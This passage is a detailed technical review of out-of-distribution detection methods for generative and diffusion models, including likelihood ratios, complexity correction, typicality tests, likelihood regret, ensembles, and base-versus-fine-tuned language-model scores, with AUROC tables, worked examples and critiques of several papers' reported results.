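Ren and colleagues tuned *μ* and the strength of the penalty on OOD data that differ from the test data. For clothing images, they used the printed letters of notMNIST and chose *μ* = 0.3 in most runs. For CIFAR-10, they used greyscale versions of its images and chose *μ* = 0.1. For DNA, they used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and chose *μ* = 0.1 with a weak penalty.

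They also tuned without real OOD data, using slightly altered in-distribution inputs as OOD examples. For DNA, they changed 10% of the letters, based on the typical similarity of related bacteria, and arrived at the same settings as before. For clothing images, they changed 2% of the pixels. They then selected a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.3, and AUROC on MNIST was still 95.8%.

They conclude that the settings are easy to tune, but their own results for clothing are less reassuring. In the tuning run they report, the settings chosen with simulated data had an AUROC of only 41.4% on notMNIST, which is below chance, while the best settings reached 79.8%. If it met letters instead of digits, a detector tuned on simulated data would more often than not have rated a letter as more typical of the training data than an item of clothing.

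#### Learning the ratio directly

A classifier can estimate the ratio without modelling either density. If it is trained on equal numbers of inputs from *p*<sub>in</sub> and *p*<sub>out</sub> and gives an input an 80% probability of coming from *p*<sub>out</sub>, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this method to the feature vector of each pixel in an image, using other images as a stand-in for *p*<sub>out</sub>.

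The results then depend heavily on the noisy images that stand in for out-of-distribution data. When Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to separate clean images from noisy ones, its AUROC was 45.5% for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 50.8% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In principle, the classifier estimates the same ratio as their two generative models. But it can succeed in training by recognising the noise, which a clean MNIST digit doesn't have. The generative models each had to describe whole images, which seems to have generalised better to images from neither training set.

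### A compressor as the second model

A general-purpose image compressor can replace the background model, so there is no need to train one. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) observed in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* that simple images get high likelihoods. To test this in isolation, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks and enlarged the result to its original size. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned steadily higher likelihoods as the noise became coarser, up to a single plain colour.

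They then measured complexity as *L*(*x*), the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between *L* and the log-likelihood ranged from −0.90 to −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. File size alone had an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, close to the 8.3% for Glow's likelihood. The gap was larger on photographs of faces, where file size had 41.4% and the likelihood had 62.1%.

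The corrected score subtracts one code length from the other:

*S*(*x*) = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*x*) / *D* − *L*(*x*)

Suppose a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 3. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives −1.5 for the photograph and −0.6 for the house number, and the higher score marks the house number as more suspicious. A compressor that stores an image in *n* bits implicitly gives it a probability of 2<sup>−*n*</sup>, so this score too is a likelihood ratio. Using the score assumes that the trained model improves on the compressor more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

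The next table gives AUROC in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10, with the compressor FLIF.

| OOD data | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 2.4 | 100 | 0.6 | 100 |
| SVHN | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| Traffic signs | 60.9 | 93.1 | 59.9 | 87.0 |
| CelebA | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 58.9 |
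| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction works well on simple images and much less well on near-OOD data. Serrà and colleagues compared each dataset with the CIFAR-10 *training* images, so held-out CIFAR-10 images (last row) should score 50%. With Glow they scored 61.8%, which means the score partly detects whether the model has seen an image before. This probably also explains some of the 73.6% on CIFAR-100. With PixelCNN++ the effect is small, and CIFAR-100 is almost undetectable.

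The score from Serrà and colleagues requires the user to choose a compressor, although they call it parameter-free. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, AUROC on MNIST was 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, JPEG2000 was the best of the three at 97.4%, and PNG gave 78.7%. Choosing the compressor that produces the smallest files is sensible and needs no OOD data. This rule would nearly always have selected FLIF here. FLIF worked well on both pairs but not on Tiny ImageNet, where JPEG2000 reached 87.5%.

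The corrected score's performance also depends on the size of the generative model. On SVHN, its AUROC was 76.5% with a small Glow model and 95.0% with the largest. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies the complexity correction to diffusion models.

### The typicality test

A typicality test checks whether the likelihood is unusually high or unusually low. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of a typical OOD input lies about 29 standard deviations above the ID average, so a two-sided test would flag it on its own.

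Likelihoods from real models overlap far more than this. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore designed their test for groups of *M* inputs that come from the same source. It flags the whole group if

|(1/*M*) Σ<sub>*m*</sub> −log *p*(*x<sub>m</sub>*) − *ĥ*| > ε

where *ĥ* is the average of −log *p*(*x*) over the training data. Averaging helps because random variation shrinks with the square root of *M* while a real difference between the sources stays the same. If OOD inputs lie one standard deviation from the ID average, the mean of 25 of them lies five standard deviations of the group mean away.

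To set ε, Nalisnick and colleagues draw 50 random groups of size *M* from held-out ID data, compute the left-hand side for each, and take the 99th percentile. This can be done before the detector is in use. They first estimated *ĥ* from images generated by the model, which is closer to the definition of entropy. With Glow trained on clothing, that version flagged no notMNIST groups at any of the three sizes in the table below, because the likelihoods of the generated images were more spread out.

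The table shows the percentage of groups that the test flagged, not AUROC values. On ID test data, the test flagged between 0 and 5% of the groups.

| Model and training data | OOD data | *M* = 2 | *M* = 10 | *M* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 8 | 69 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | notMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |
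| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |

The test flags every batch of ten house-number images but less than half of the pairs. An ordinary *t*-test on the likelihoods performed about as well, flagging 44% of the pairs, so the gain comes mainly from averaging the likelihoods over a batch and flagging averages that are too high as well as too low.

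Larger groups don't help if the averages coincide. PixelCNN gives notMNIST's letters almost the same likelihoods as clothing, and the test missed them at every group size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 groups even at *M* = 150. The two datasets have no classes in common, although Nalisnick and colleagues call CIFAR-10 a subset of CIFAR-100 and therefore find this result unsurprising. With Glow trained on CelebA, the average for CIFAR images was closer to *ĥ* than the average for held-out faces, so no threshold could flag the CIFAR images and accept the faces. PixelCNN and the VAE separated these datasets better, so success depends on the model as well as the data.

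The test needs groups of inputs, which limits its use. A hospital that receives one unusual scan among many ordinary ones has no group of unusual scans to average, and including the ordinary ones dilutes the signal. Serrà and colleagues tried the single-input version, which scores an image by how far its log-likelihood lies from the average. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on SVHN was 84.5%, up from 8.3% for the plain likelihood. On CelebA its AUROC was 45.8%, below the plain likelihood's 62.1%. Elsewhere in their paper, a comparison of AUROC values lists 42% and 14% for the typicality test. Those figures are the shares of flagged pairs from the table above, so the comparison makes the test look worse than it is.

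### Likelihood regret

In *Likelihood Regret*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) found that the likelihood ratio and the complexity correction can perform poorly on a VAE, although the papers that proposed them report good results on other models. Their likelihood regret score uses a weakness specific to VAEs, whose lower bound on log *p*(*x*) is loose when the encoder produces a poor code. The encoder has learned to produce good codes for images like those in the training set, so a poor code suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

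The regret of an image is the amount by which a better code would raise the bound:

*S*(*x*) = max<sub>*q*</sub> *L*(*x*; *q*) − *L*(*x*; *q*<sub>enc</sub>)

Here *L*(*x*; *q*) is the bound computed with a distribution *q* over codes, and *q*<sub>enc</sub> is the encoder's distribution. To find the maximum, Xiao and colleagues either adjust *q* directly or train the encoder further on this one image. They keep the decoder fixed in both cases.

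If a familiar image has a bound of −2,030 and the best code raises it to −2,010, its regret is 20. The bound for an unfamiliar but simple image might rise from −1,800 to −1,650, which gives a regret of 150 despite the image's higher likelihood.

The fixed decoder is essential. When Xiao and colleagues also trained the decoder on the test image, the model could fit almost anything, and AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN dropped to 19.5%. The small code limits how far the rest of the model can adapt. Flows and autoregressive models have no such limit, so using the score with them requires some other restriction on what may change.

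The next table gives AUROC in per cent for a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. The complexity correction uses PNG.

| OOD data | Likelihood | Regret | Complexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 79.2 |
| SVHN | 19.3 | 87.5 | 91.2 | 26.5 |
| CelebA | 46.5 | 71.4 | 64.1 | 44.7 |
| LSUN | 49.4 | 69.1 | 62.4 | 63.2 |
| Plain colours | 25.8 | 97.4 | 100 | 47.0 |
| Noise | 100 | 99.4 | 3.2 | 100 |

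Regret is the only corrected score here that never falls below chance, but it isn't always the best. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, its 71.4% on faces is fair and its 69.1% on scenes is poor. Xiao and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves on VAEs, which those methods weren't designed for, so the comparison is better evidence of how the methods perform on VAEs than of how they perform in general.

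With a VAE, the complexity correction fails on noise because it subtracts too much. Noise hardly compresses, so *L*(*x*) is very large. Under Glow, the likelihood of noise is low enough to outweigh this. Under the VAE, the gap in likelihood between noise and CIFAR-10 images is only about a third as large, so the subtraction reverses their order. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the likelihood ratio does poorly with a VAE because the VAE smooths out pixel-level detail, which leaves little contrast between the main model and the background model.

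Computing the regret took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as estimating the likelihood. The method also depends on the VAE not overfitting. When larger VAEs overfitted the training images, regret also rose for held-out CIFAR-10 images, and AUROC dropped slightly.

### Several models: WAIC

Separately trained models should agree about familiar inputs and may disagree about others. Choi and colleagues use this in a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), a statistical correction for overfitting. They train five models from different random starting points and compute

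*S*(*x*) = −E<sub>θ</sub>[log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)] + Var<sub>θ</sub>[log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*)]

where the mean and the variance run over the models θ. If the log-likelihoods of a photograph average −4,000 with a variance of 100, it scores 4,100. A house number with an average of −3,000 and a variance of 5,000 scores 8,000, so the disagreement outweighs its higher likelihood.

The balance between the mean and the variance depends on the units. Expressing a CIFAR-10 model's log-likelihood per dimension divides the mean by 3,072 and the variance by about 9.4 million, so the variance would hardly affect the score. The formula gives no reason to prefer one unit for images over another.

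Choi and colleagues didn't expect WAIC to detect inputs that are atypical because their likelihood is too high. When they fitted ensembles to samples from a Gaussian, WAIC was most favourable at the centre, where the density is also highest. Yet with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, they reported an AUROC of 100% on SVHN and 99.7% on CelebA. Distances from the centre of Glow's latent Gaussian varied more across their five models for SVHN and CelebA images than for CIFAR-10 images.

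Others could not reproduce this. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models and found that WAIC rated SVHN house numbers as about as familiar as CIFAR-10 images, or more so, with overlapping values. Using the original optimiser and stopping rule did not help. Ren and colleagues used five PixelCNN++ models and got 14.6% on SVHN and 22.1% for clothing against digits. On DNA, WAIC reached 62.8%, about the same as a single model's likelihood. Disagreement among models may well help in some set-ups, but it depends on training details that nobody has identified in these papers, so the original result is a weak basis for a detector.

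### Several statistics: DoSE

A strange input can have an ordinary log-likelihood, like the vector in the Gaussian example with one value of 55.4 and zeros elsewhere. A second statistic can detect it, such as the largest value in the vector, which almost never exceeds 5 in samples from that distribution.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turn this into a general method, DoSE. It takes a trained generative model and proceeds as follows:

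1. Compute several statistics for each training input, for example its log-likelihood.
2. Fit a simple density to these statistics, with a method that assumes no particular shape.
3. Compute the same statistics for a new input, and flag it if their combination is rare.

When the log-likelihood is the only statistic, this amounts to a typicality test for single inputs. When the likelihoods form several clusters, it differs from the version that measures distance from the average, because a value between two clusters is rare even if it equals the average.

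DoSE needs neither labels nor OOD examples, and estimating a density is much easier for a handful of statistics than for 3,072 pixel values. However, someone has to choose the statistics, and the method can only detect inputs that are unusual in at least one of them or in their combination. It would still miss the vector in the example if the largest value were not among the chosen statistics.

### Fine-tuned and base language models

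A fine-tuned language model comes with a ready-made background model, namely the base model from which its developers started. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) uses the ratio between the two as an OOD score, in experiments with Llama and Mistral models. In the convention used here, it is

*S*(*x*) = log *p*<sub>base</sub>(*x*) − log *p*<sub>tuned</sub>(*x*)

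Autoregressive language models predict text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the log-likelihood of a text is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The score therefore adds up how much fine-tuning lowered or raised each token's log-probability.

Suppose a bank has fine-tuned a model on its customers' requests. A long question about a mortgage has a log-likelihood of −60 under the base model and −35 under the tuned one. A short remark about the weather has −20 and −22. The tuned model alone would rank the remark as more familiar, because short, common sentences get high likelihoods. The log-likelihood ratio, base minus tuned, is −25 for the question and 2 for the remark, which correctly ranks the question as more familiar.

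This follows the same reasoning as the background model of Ren and colleagues, with ordinary text in place of noisy inputs. Length, grammar and common words affect both likelihoods, so their effects largely cancel. The user doesn't have to choose a noise rate or train a second model, but does need the token probabilities from both models. The score relies on fine-tuning raising the probability of ID text more than that of other text. If a request to a different company is phrased very similarly, fine-tuning might make it more likely too, and the ratio would then separate it less clearly from ID text.

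Distance scores are an alternative for the same models. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) compared detectors on large language models that they had fine-tuned to generate text. A simple cosine distance, which measures the angle between feature vectors, performed best. Their study predates the 2024 paper on the ratio, so it doesn't show whether cosine distance or the ratio works better.

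## Diffusion models as detectors

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. It can also supply a likelihood, but, as with flows, the likelihood fails to detect images of house numbers (SVHN) as out-of-distribution. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, report an AUROC of 18.0% on SVHN for the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors in this section therefore use the denoising itself. Some compare an image with a restored copy, and others compute statistics from the noise that the network predicts.

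### Noising, denoising and the score function

Training starts by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. At noise level *t*, a clean image *x*<sub>0</sub> becomes

*x<sub>t</sub>* = √ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub> · *x*<sub>0</sub> + √(1 − ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub>) · ε

Here ε is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub> falls from 1 (no noise) to almost 0 (only noise), often over 1,000 levels. The network receives *x<sub>t</sub>* and *t* and learns to predict ε.

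The predicted noise also gives an estimate of the clean image. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, its noise is 1 and ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub> is 0.36. The noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the network predicts noise of 0.85, the estimated clean value is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.85)/0.6 = 0.7. A single estimate is poor when there is a lot of noise, so the model usually removes the noise in many small steps, each requiring a pass through the network. Starting from pure noise produces a new image, while starting from a partly noised image produces a reconstruction of the original image.

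The predicted noise ε̂ also gives the score function, which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images:

∇ log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>*) ≈ −ε̂ / √(1 − ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub>)

The score function is the slope of the log-density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Despite its name, it is not an OOD score. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian it equals −*x*, so it is −3 at *x* = 3 and 0 at the centre. It does not give the height of the log-density, so a high peak and a low peak both have a score of zero.

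### Reconstruction from many noise levels

Autoencoders, an older kind of reconstruction model, compress an image to a short code and rebuild it. If the code is too short, even ID images come out badly. If it is too long, the network can copy OOD images as well. In a diffusion model, the amount of noise has the same effect as the length of the code, and the user can change it after training. Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, use this to try many settings with one network:

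1. Train a diffusion model with 1,000 noise levels on ID images.
2. Add noise to the test image at 100 evenly spaced levels, from 10 to 1,000.
3. Denoise each noisy version to get 100 reconstructions.
4. Compare each reconstruction with the original in two ways: by the mean squared error of the pixels, and by LPIPS, a perceptual distance between the two images' features in a pretrained network (here the image classifier AlexNet).
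5. Express each of the 200 errors as a number of standard deviations above the average for held-out ID images, and take the mean.

If held-out images have an average error of 0.02 at some noise level, with a standard deviation of 0.005, an error of 0.035 has a z-score of 3.

With a model trained on SVHN, house numbers stayed recognisable up to a noise level of about 500 to 600, while OOD images began to change at about 100. Above level 700 the output was practically a new image, so the highest levels added little for images of this size.

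The table gives AUROC in per cent. DoSE, the method that combines several statistics of a generative model, uses Glow here.

| ID and OOD data | DoSE | Pixel error only | LPIPS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | 98.1 | 92.4 | 95.4 | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 96.4 | 40.2 | 98.5 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 54.6 | 70.3 | 50.5 | 68.5 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
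| SVHN, CelebA | 99.9 | 99.7 | 87.5 | 99.6 |
| CIFAR-10, same images upside down | 51.0 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 63.2 |

The combined score beat DoSE on 13 of 15 pairs, though by less than one point on four of them. It isn't always the best reconstruction method. A plain autoencoder did better on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, reaching 75.3%.

Graham and colleagues used a medical dataset with six kinds of scan, such as hand X-rays and head CTs, training on one kind at a time and treating the others as OOD. AUROC was at least 99.3% in every case. These are far-OOD tests, so they give little evidence of whether the method would detect an unusual finding on the kind of scan it was trained on.

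### Filling in masked images

Liu and colleagues remove part of the image instead of covering all of it with noise. Their method, Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), works as follows:

1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and mask half of the squares in a checkerboard pattern.
2. Let a diffusion model trained on ID images fill in the masked squares.
3. Measure the LPIPS distance between the result and the original.
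4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the masked and visible squares each time, and take the median distance.

The model fills the gaps by denoising from pure noise. At each step, the method overwrites the visible squares with the original image, noised to the current level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. When the gap was one large square in the middle of a handwritten digit, too little of the digit remained to guide the model, and AUROC for MNIST against KMNIST fell below 50%.

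LMD had an average AUROC of 90.7% over 12 pairs of datasets, compared with 83.3% for the complexity correction and 58.1% for the likelihood, both computed with diffusion models. It did best with simple OOD images, reaching 99.2% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. With the two datasets swapped, it scored 91.4%, below the likelihood's 97.4%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored only 60.7%.

Masking is not essential. When Liu and colleagues noised the images to level 500 and denoised them, AUROC on SVHN was still 97.6%.

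### What the perceptual distance contributes

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, both reconstruction methods depend on the perceptual distance. With pixel error instead of LPIPS, LMD's AUROC drops from 99.2% to 15.5%, and Graham and colleagues' method scores 40.2%. SVHN's house numbers have large smooth areas, so even a poor reconstruction of one can have a smaller pixel error than a good reconstruction of a detailed photograph. Pixel error therefore tends to make simple images look in-distribution, much as likelihood does.

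LPIPS avoids this by comparing features that a network learned from other photographs. The detector therefore depends on data from outside the ID set, even though the diffusion model was trained only on ID images. The features also limit which differences the detector can detect. LPIPS alone was close to chance at separating CIFAR-10 from CelebA, where pixel error did better.

Replacing LPIPS with SimCLRv2 features improved LMD's detection of near-OOD data, raising its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 60.7% to 71.3%. A Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features reached 80.6% without a diffusion model, so the reconstruction seems to lose useful information on this pair of datasets.

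### Identifying the kind of shift

Different error measures detect different images, so keeping the measures separate might reveal what kind of shift has occurred. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DISC. A user might want to clean up a corrupted image but collect more training data for a new class, and a single OOD score doesn't help them choose.

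They support the method with a proof that any single statistic has blind spots. For example, a standard Gaussian and a copy with all negative values made positive produce the same values of *x*², so no threshold on *x*² can separate them. As with DoSE, adding statistics reduces the blind spots but doesn't remove them.

DISC noises an image to 20 levels for CIFAR-10 or 10 for ImageNet. At each level it compares the image before and after denoising, using several measures:

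- pixel error and LPIPS
- structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and texture
- local complexity, which measures how stable the network's internal representation is under small changes
- differences in texture and frequency statistics, which need no trained network

Jaziri and colleagues combine all the results into one long vector per image. For ordinary detection, they train an isolation forest on ID vectors alone. This algorithm looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. To identify the kind of shift, they either group the vectors without using labels or train a small network on labelled examples.

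A "kind of shift" here means one dataset or corruption. For CIFAR-10, the five kinds are adversarial images, mirrored images, images with a black patch, butterflies and MNIST digits. The next table shows detection AUROC and the small network's accuracy in naming the kind, both in per cent. Guessing among five equally common kinds would give 20% accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, kind | ImageNet, AUROC | ImageNet, kind |
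|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 82.6 | 37.6 | 50.2 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary scores combined | – | 70.8 | – | 33.7 |
| Diffusion, pixel error only | 75.3 | 38.2 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| DISC | 82.6 | 71.3 | 72.8 | 62.0 |

On CIFAR-10, DISC detects OOD images no better than the softmax baseline. It is better at identifying the kind of OOD image, but this advantage almost disappears once the ordinary scores are combined, so it comes from using several scores rather than from diffusion. On ImageNet, DISC is clearly better at both tasks. But the images were only 64 × 64 pixels, and if the ResNet-50 behind the ordinary scores received them at that size, its weak results may partly reflect the low resolution.

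The small network needs labelled examples of every kind of shift, so it can't identify a kind that nobody foresaw. Grouping without labels avoids this problem but reached only 51.2% on CIFAR-10 and 47.8% on ImageNet.

LPIPS matters less here than in the earlier methods. Removing it lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet from 62.0% to 59.1%, and removing the wavelet statistics, which describe frequencies, lowered it to 58.7%. For plain detection, a simple texture statistic computed over the noise levels reached an average AUROC of 71.0%, close to the 72.8% for all the features combined.

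The approach also works on tabular data. Jaziri and colleagues combine squared error with a check on whether denoising preserves the order of the features. With an isolation forest, this combination gave an average AUROC of 86%, against 85% for squared error alone.

### Statistics of the denoising path

A detector can also use the noise predictions directly, without reconstructing the image. DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024), computes statistics of the path an image takes through the noise levels.

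Li, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry over Density*, build on it with a method called UFCOD, which needs no new diffusion model for each set of ID data. They train one model on CelebA's faces and use it for every task. The user supplies only 80 to 150 unlabelled images from the new domain. The method has four steps:

1. Noise an image to ten levels, with the same random noise each time, and record the network's prediction ε̂<sub>*t*</sub> at each level.
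2. Reduce the ten predictions to two numbers, Path Energy *f*<sub>1</sub> and Dynamics Energy *f*<sub>2</sub>.
3. Do the same for the reference images from the new domain.
4. Score the image by its distance to the reference images in this two-dimensional space, with the most weight on the closest ones.

The two numbers are

*f*<sub>1</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ε̂<sub>*t*</sub>‖²  and  *f*<sub>2</sub> = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ‖ε̂<sub>*t*+1</sub> − ε̂<sub>*t*</sub>‖²

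For a single pixel with predictions 1, 2 and 2 at three levels, *f*<sub>1</sub> is 9 and *f*<sub>2</sub> is 1. With predictions 2, 0 and 2, *f*<sub>1</sub> is similar at 8, but *f*<sub>2</sub> rises to 8 because the predictions change more from level to level.

Li and colleagues report these AUROC values in per cent:

| ID and OOD data | DiffPath | UFCOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 91.0 | 95.1 |
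| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, Textures | 92.3 | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.0 | 54.7 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 93.9 | 97.3 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Average of 12 pairs | 93.1 | 93.7 |

A model that has seen only faces can help separate photographs of objects from house numbers, but near-OOD detection remains close to chance. The small reference set also looks workable. Li and colleagues select representative images for it, which could require a larger pool to choose from, but choosing images at random lowered the average AUROC by only one point in one of their experiments.

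The exact figures are less certain, because the text of the paper contradicts its main results in several places. For CIFAR-10 against Textures, for example, UFCOD scores 95.4% and beats DiffPath according to the text, but scores 88.3% and loses to it in the table. The comparison with reconstruction methods isn't reliable either. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Li and colleagues report 8.5% for the method of Graham and colleagues and 4.6% for LMD, but the original papers report 97.9% and 99.2%. They also wrongly describe LMD as a likelihood method.

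The UFCOD paper's explanation of why its method works also doesn't fit its measurements. The paper argues that OOD images have higher energy because the network's predictions are unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, but the faces used to train the model have the highest average Path Energy, at 5.62, compared with 4.21 for CIFAR-10 and 3.87 for SVHN. *NODI* (2024) had already warned that the size of the predicted noise need not grow as inputs become more unusual. UFCOD can still succeed because it flags images whose energy differs from that of the reference images in either direction.

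### Which methods still use a density

Both reconstruction methods use the distance between an image and its restored version as the OOD score, without computing *p*(*x*). The training density still affects how the model restores the image, since the predicted noise approximates the slope of the log-density. DISC doesn't compute a density either, although its isolation forest tends to flag vectors in sparse regions.

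Path statistics are more closely tied to density. By the formula for the score function, Path Energy equals

*f*<sub>1</sub> ≈ Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (1 − ᾱ<sub>*t*</sub>) ‖∇ log *p*(*x<sub>t</sub>*)‖²

so it measures how steep the log-density is along the path, without using its height. UFCOD's last step is a soft version of the nearest-neighbour distance, which, like the kNN score, can serve as an estimate of density in feature space.

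Li and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as geometric instead of density-based. To test this, they applied different scores to the same six path statistics. A mixture of Gaussians, which they count as density-based, averaged 83.9% AUROC. The kNN and Mahalanobis distances, which they count as geometric, averaged 83.7% and 84.5%. UFCOD's own score averaged 86.9%, but it used two statistics instead of six, so the choice of statistics may explain the gain. The two categories also partly overlap, because the Mahalanobis distance is itself based on a Gaussian density.

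### Computing cost

The detectors differ greatly in how many times they run the diffusion network for each image. A softmax score needs only one pass through the classifier.

| Method | Network passes per image | Uses LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Graham and colleagues, 100 reconstructions | 5,050 | yes |
| Graham and colleagues, 25 reconstructions | 1,225 | yes |
| Graham and colleagues, 13 reconstructions | 637 | yes |
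| LMD | 10 × the number of denoising steps | yes |
| DISC | 10 to 20 denoising steps, plus the cost of its measures | yes |
| UFCOD | 10 | no |

The figure of 5,050 passes already relies on a fast sampler that covers the 1,000 noise levels in 100 steps. Without it, 100 reconstructions would take 50,500 passes. Using 25 reconstructions instead of 100 lowered the average AUROC by only 0.6 points, and using 13 lowered it by 1.5. LMD would need 10,000 passes with a 1,000-step sampler, but samplers with 10 to 20 steps could reduce this to 100 or 200. Liu and colleagues leave these faster samplers for future work and consider LMD too slow for real-time use.

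DISC could need less computation if it used fewer noise levels. In an ImageNet experiment, it identified the type of shift with 56.8% accuracy using only the best noise level, compared with 60.6% using all of them. UFCOD takes about 0.1 seconds per image on one GPU.

Running reconstructions in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. Graham and colleagues suggest their method could suit medical imaging, where a warning within minutes may be soon enough, but not self-driving cars.

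## The performance metrics that the surveys list

Nearly all the results so far are AUROC or FPR95 values. Papers also report AUPR, detection error, F-scores and several kinds of accuracy, and two papers can give different numbers for the same detector under the same metric name. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) refers readers to the surveys by Yang and colleagues and Salehi and colleagues for an overview of the common metrics. Both surveys begin by distinguishing several related tasks, because the choice of metrics depends partly on the task.

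### How the surveys divide the field

In their 2021 survey, revised in July 2022, Yang and colleagues treat OOD detection as one of five tasks that involve detecting unusual inputs. They distinguish the tasks by whether the detector is meant to find semantic or covariate shift, whether the ID data have one class or several, whether the system must also classify the ID inputs, and whether it learns from training data first or receives all the data at once.

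| Task | Shift to detect | ID data | Must classify ID inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (sensory) | covariate | treated as one group | no | damaged items on a production line |
| Novelty detection | semantic | one or several classes | no | train on one digit, flag the other nine |
| Open-set recognition | semantic | several classes | yes | train on six digits, recognise these and flag the other four |
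| OOD detection | mainly semantic | several classes | yes | train on CIFAR-10, flag SVHN |
| Outlier detection | either | the majority of the data | no | find a few stray digits in a collection of sevens |

Outlier detection is the only one of the five tasks in which the detector receives all the data at once, including the outliers. One form of anomaly detection, semantic anomaly detection, is the same task as novelty detection.

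According to Yang and colleagues, open-set recognition and OOD detection address the same problem, but researchers test them differently. Tests of open-set recognition usually split one dataset by class, while tests of OOD detection bring in other datasets. Researchers in open-set recognition also discourage the use of extra training data, whereas some OOD detectors train on collected OOD images. OOD detection also covers more kinds of learning tasks, such as giving one image several labels.

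Yang and colleagues sort the methods into four overlapping groups, based on classification, density, distance or reconstruction. They list the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues under classification, density and distance, which is reasonable because the method takes features from a classifier, fits Gaussians to them and measures a distance.

Salehi and colleagues cover many of the same topics but define some categories differently. They treat novelty detection as open-set recognition with a single known class, and say anomaly detection differs in that its training data may contain unlabelled anomalies. They divide methods into generative ones, which model the inputs, and discriminative ones, which model the labels given the inputs. Most of the survey describes individual methods with their formulas, and one table lists the score that each of 24 methods uses. They aim to show that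 researchers in separate fields have invented the same ideas under different names. For example, training on outliers from other datasets is called "outlier exposure" in one paper and "background modeling" in another, and closely resembles semi-supervised anomaly detection.

The 2024 survey by Lu and colleagues covers only OOD detection and groups methods by what the user can do with the model. Training-driven methods, such as CIDER, need control over the training. Training-agnostic methods, such as a kNN score on an existing classifier, work with a finished model, though some keep learning from the test inputs. A third group uses large pretrained models such as CLIP, and Lu and colleagues divide it by whether a method needs only the class names, a few ID images, or the full training set. This grouping is more useful for choosing a method, because someone who can't retrain a model can skip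 the first group.

Lu and colleagues list only AUROC, AUPR and FPR95 as metrics for OOD detection. When they compare OOD detection with anomaly detection, they mention that practical evaluations also consider detection delay, the cost of errors, how well people can interpret the result and the computing power needed.
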